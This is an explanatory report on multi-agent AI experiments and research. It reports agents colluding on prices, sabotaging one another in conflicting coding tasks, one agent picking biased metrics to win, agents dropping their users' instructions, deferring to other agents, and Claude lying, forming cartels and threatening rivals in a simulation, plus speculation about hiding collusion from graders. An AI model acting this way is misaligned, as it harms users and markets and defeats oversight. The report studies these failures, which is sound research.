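Anthropic also tested whether groups use what their members know. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while each decisive fact was known to only one agent. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of agents running on the other models.

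Most groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the discussion drew them towards the shared evidence. The models could weigh the facts, since a single agent that had all of them was right nearly every time. But the groups failed to bring facts held by individual agents into their decisions. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro never asked what the landing crew knew.

Unlike this task, which rewards an agent for listening to one dissenter, a companion test rewards it for ignoring one. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could discover this only by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

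Simply training agents to be more trusting would improve the first result and probably worsen the second. Anthropic notes that people do not rely on a single level of trust either. Markets, courts and reputations penalize people who mislead others, and agents have nothing equivalent yet. Anthropic also reports that every model had learned in the abstract that sources have interests and that agreement is not proof. The models did not apply this knowledge unprompted, so post-training is a more natural way to address the problem than adding more text to pretraining.

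### Price fixing and incompatible instructions

Groups of agents can also coordinate when they should not. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods. The agents had identical wholesale costs and were each told to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

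The explicit agreements are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are less clear evidence, because copies of one model that face the same costs may pick the same price without coordinating. The price level would help show whether the agents colluded, and so would Tran and Yu's test of forcing one agent to cut its price.

In a further experiment, inspired by something Anthropic had seen in real use, three copies of a model were each told to convert the same program into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others. Within the four hours allowed, agents on every model came to assume the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with one another's work.

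Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and counted a truce when all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as by stopping work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, repaired the damage and asked a person to decide.

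The 98% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of the truces came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed its action. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to keep whichever version performed best, and the agents whose versions lost dropped their users' instructions. One agent looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own version. It is unclear whether the users would have accepted the terms their agents agreed to.

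Training agents on tasks they do alone may contribute to such conflicts. An agent rewarded for finishing a task gets no reward for stopping to ask unless the developer adds one. Anthropic suspects the conflicts arise because agents fail to consider how others will react and judge poorly when to stop and ask a person.

### Capability or undisclosed training

Newer models did better in most of these experiments. This may be because they are more capable in general, and Anthropic found that more intelligent models succeed more often with hidden facts. But Anthropic also concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", and notes that its more capable Mythos models often shut other agents out before resolving a conflict productively.

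In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) compared capability and cooperation directly. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four particular pieces. Agents could see who held what, and sending a piece cost nothing. The prompt told them to maximise the group's total revenue, although an agent's payoff depended only on the tasks it completed. With perfect play, a group finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

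To find out why groups fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange. In one version, the software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In another, the software answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to make requests and complete their tasks. The table gives results as percentages of perfect play.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
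|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 94.9% when replies were automatic, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. Groups of o3 agents failed because the agents did not share what they had. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for information and finishing tasks. An average score would not show this difference, and the two models would need different training.

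The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weaker than Yadav and colleagues suggest. In normal play, it answered 94.6% of requests, and its groups did much better than when the software automatically requested everything. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed the agents with messages, which could explain the low score.

Across the eight models in the study, all from 2025, the correlation between performance and a general measure of capability was only 0.16. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. The results show that more capable models don't always cooperate better, but they don't rule out a general tendency to do so.

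Small changes had large effects. A 10% bonus for each truthful reply improved cooperation in models that had withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the scores of models that struggled with the procedure. The agents evidently had the necessary skills. Training that rewarded only an agent's own success might have produced the habit of withholding information, but Yadav and colleagues did not compare models with different training.

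Undisclosed training could explain at least part of the improvement in Claude models. The strongest hint comes from the test with hidden facts, which almost any model could solve alone but only Mythos 5 could usually solve in a group. Sonnet 5 also shared more code than Mythos Preview, which is hard to explain if coordination depends only on capability. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) thinks Anthropic is probably training models to work as sub-agents but says this needs confirming. Even if it is, the newer models also differ from the older ones in their data and the rest of their post-training, and these differences could also contribute to the improvement.

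### Side effects of coordination training

Training models to coordinate can also teach them unintended behaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI writes that it believes unsanctioned collaboration among its agents began as generalisation from multi-agent training. OpenAI has not published the rewards it used, so outsiders have had to guess how such training could produce this result.

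Some agents appeared to give up their own chance of success to help others. One hypothesis, put forward on an online forum, is that the developer trained them with a pooled reward, where each agent submitted its own answer but received the group's total score. Suppose five agents each succeed with probability 0.2. The expected total is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. If one gives up its attempt and its help raises the other four agents' probability of success to 0.4 each, the expected total becomes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Training on the pooled reward would then make giving up more likely. With individual rewards, the helper's expected score would fall from 0.2 to 0, so training would discourage giving up.

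More generally, if help from one of n agents raises the others' chance of success from p to q, the sacrifice pays when:

(n − 1)q > np

For five agents, q must be more than 1.25 times p, so in the example any q above 0.25 is enough. But if each agent already succeeds more than 80% of the time, no amount of help can make up for the lost attempt, because q cannot exceed 1. The hypothesis therefore predicts sacrifice mainly on hard tasks. It also assumes that the habit persists when scores are no longer pooled, since a trained model tends to repeat what worked in training.

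The arithmetic is sound, and Jha's small models showed a milder form of the effect when they learned from a shared reward to send their numbers first. But sending a number is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a score. The hypothesis also depends on a particular kind of training, because an ordinary sub-agent has no separate answer to submit and so gives up nothing when it helps.

A competing explanation, which does not require a pooled score, is that agents learn to defer when they are trained as sub-agents. Some methods for training orchestrators also reward sub-agents for the final result. A sub-agent may do best by carrying out whatever instruction it receives, without figuring out how its part contributes to the overall task. Later, it may treat a message from any other agent as an assignment. Anderson reports that OpenAI considers sub-agent training an important reason why its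 agents deferred to others. This explanation would not apply to Moonshot's method, which keeps the sub-agents' weights fixed.

The two accounts make different predictions if researchers vary the benefit to the group and the presence of a request separately. In the five-agent example, raising the other four agents to only 0.22 each would reduce the expected total to 0.88, so an agent that cares about the total should refuse.

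| Situation | Pooled-reward account | Instruction-following account |
|---|---|---|
| Help raises the others to 0.4, and another agent asks for it | Helps | Helps |
| Help raises the others to 0.4, but nobody asks | Helps | Does not help |
| Help raises the others to 0.22, and another agent asks for it | Refuses | Helps |
| Help raises the others to 0.22, and nobody asks | Does not help | Does not help |

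The agents would have to know these probabilities or be able to estimate them. Researchers would also need to rule out that an agent helps because it expects help in return. They could do this by having the agents meet only once, with no chance to return the help.

Reading the agents' written reasoning is a weaker test. Forum contributors found passages in the public record that fit each account, and Yadav and colleagues warn that such reasoning may justify a choice rather than cause it. A much more convincing test would be to train copies of one model with pooled, individual or sub-agent rewards, then give every copy the four situations above.

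Anderson expects different side effects from different kinds of training. The last column of the table adds the evidence for each.

| Training | Possible side effects | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation towards one goal | Agents defer too readily to a group; their messages become harder for people to read | OpenAI's explanation of its agents' behaviour, for the first |
| Credit for each agent's contribution | Agents leave work to others, exaggerate their part or hide it from rivals | Jha's agents withheld information when each earned its own reward |
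| Competition | Agents exploit rivals, seek power over them or resist changes to their goals | Claude's behaviour in a simulated business competition |

The last case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in the business simulation after Anthropic introduced training to resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to that training and business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8. This is better evidence about the cause than a difference between two unrelated models, although successive versions of Claude also differ in other ways.

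### Separating cooperation from collusion

Anderson's main warning is that training agents to cooperate can also lead them to collude, and training them to resist exploitation can lead to needless conflict. Agreeing on file formats takes much the same skills as agreeing on minimum prices. In both cases, agents have to find a common rule, trust one another to follow it and notice when one of them does not. The agreements differ in who authorised them and whom they harm.

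OpenAI is responding by building training environments in which models learn to distrust unauthorised instructions. This addresses the tendency to treat any message as an assignment, but the distrust has to be selective. The pairs of coding agents that Khatua and colleagues studied failed most often because agents trusted their partner's plan too little, and training that made agents generally suspicious would make this worse.

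Adding another model to penalise collusion during training may not be enough either. Anderson argues that as long as collusion earns a high reward, agents have a reason to collude more subtly or to hide it from the model that grades them.

Testing agents one at a time would miss much of this, because a group can lack a safety property that each of its members has. Anderson also warns that copies may fail together when they meet the same harmful message or file, as Anthropic's agents did in less harmful ways. More speculatively, groups may drift towards ambitious goals, because an agent with a large goal needs more help and so has more reason to recruit others. Anderson calls the 2026 evidence on this mixed.

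These observations can't measure the effect of coordination training because they lack a matched model trained without it. Piche's team compared the same models before and after training them on individual rewards, and saw cooperation disappear. Nobody outside Anthropic can make this kind of comparison for Mythos 5. Its 85% score on hidden facts could come from joint training, from better reasoning about what others know, or from practice at asking users questions.

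The missing comparison would give two copies of one pretrained model the same amount of post-training, one with other agents and one alone. Researchers would then test both copies in the same groups, including some where the right choice is to refuse to cooperate. Only the companies that own the largest commercial models have the weights, training data and computing power to run this comparison on them.
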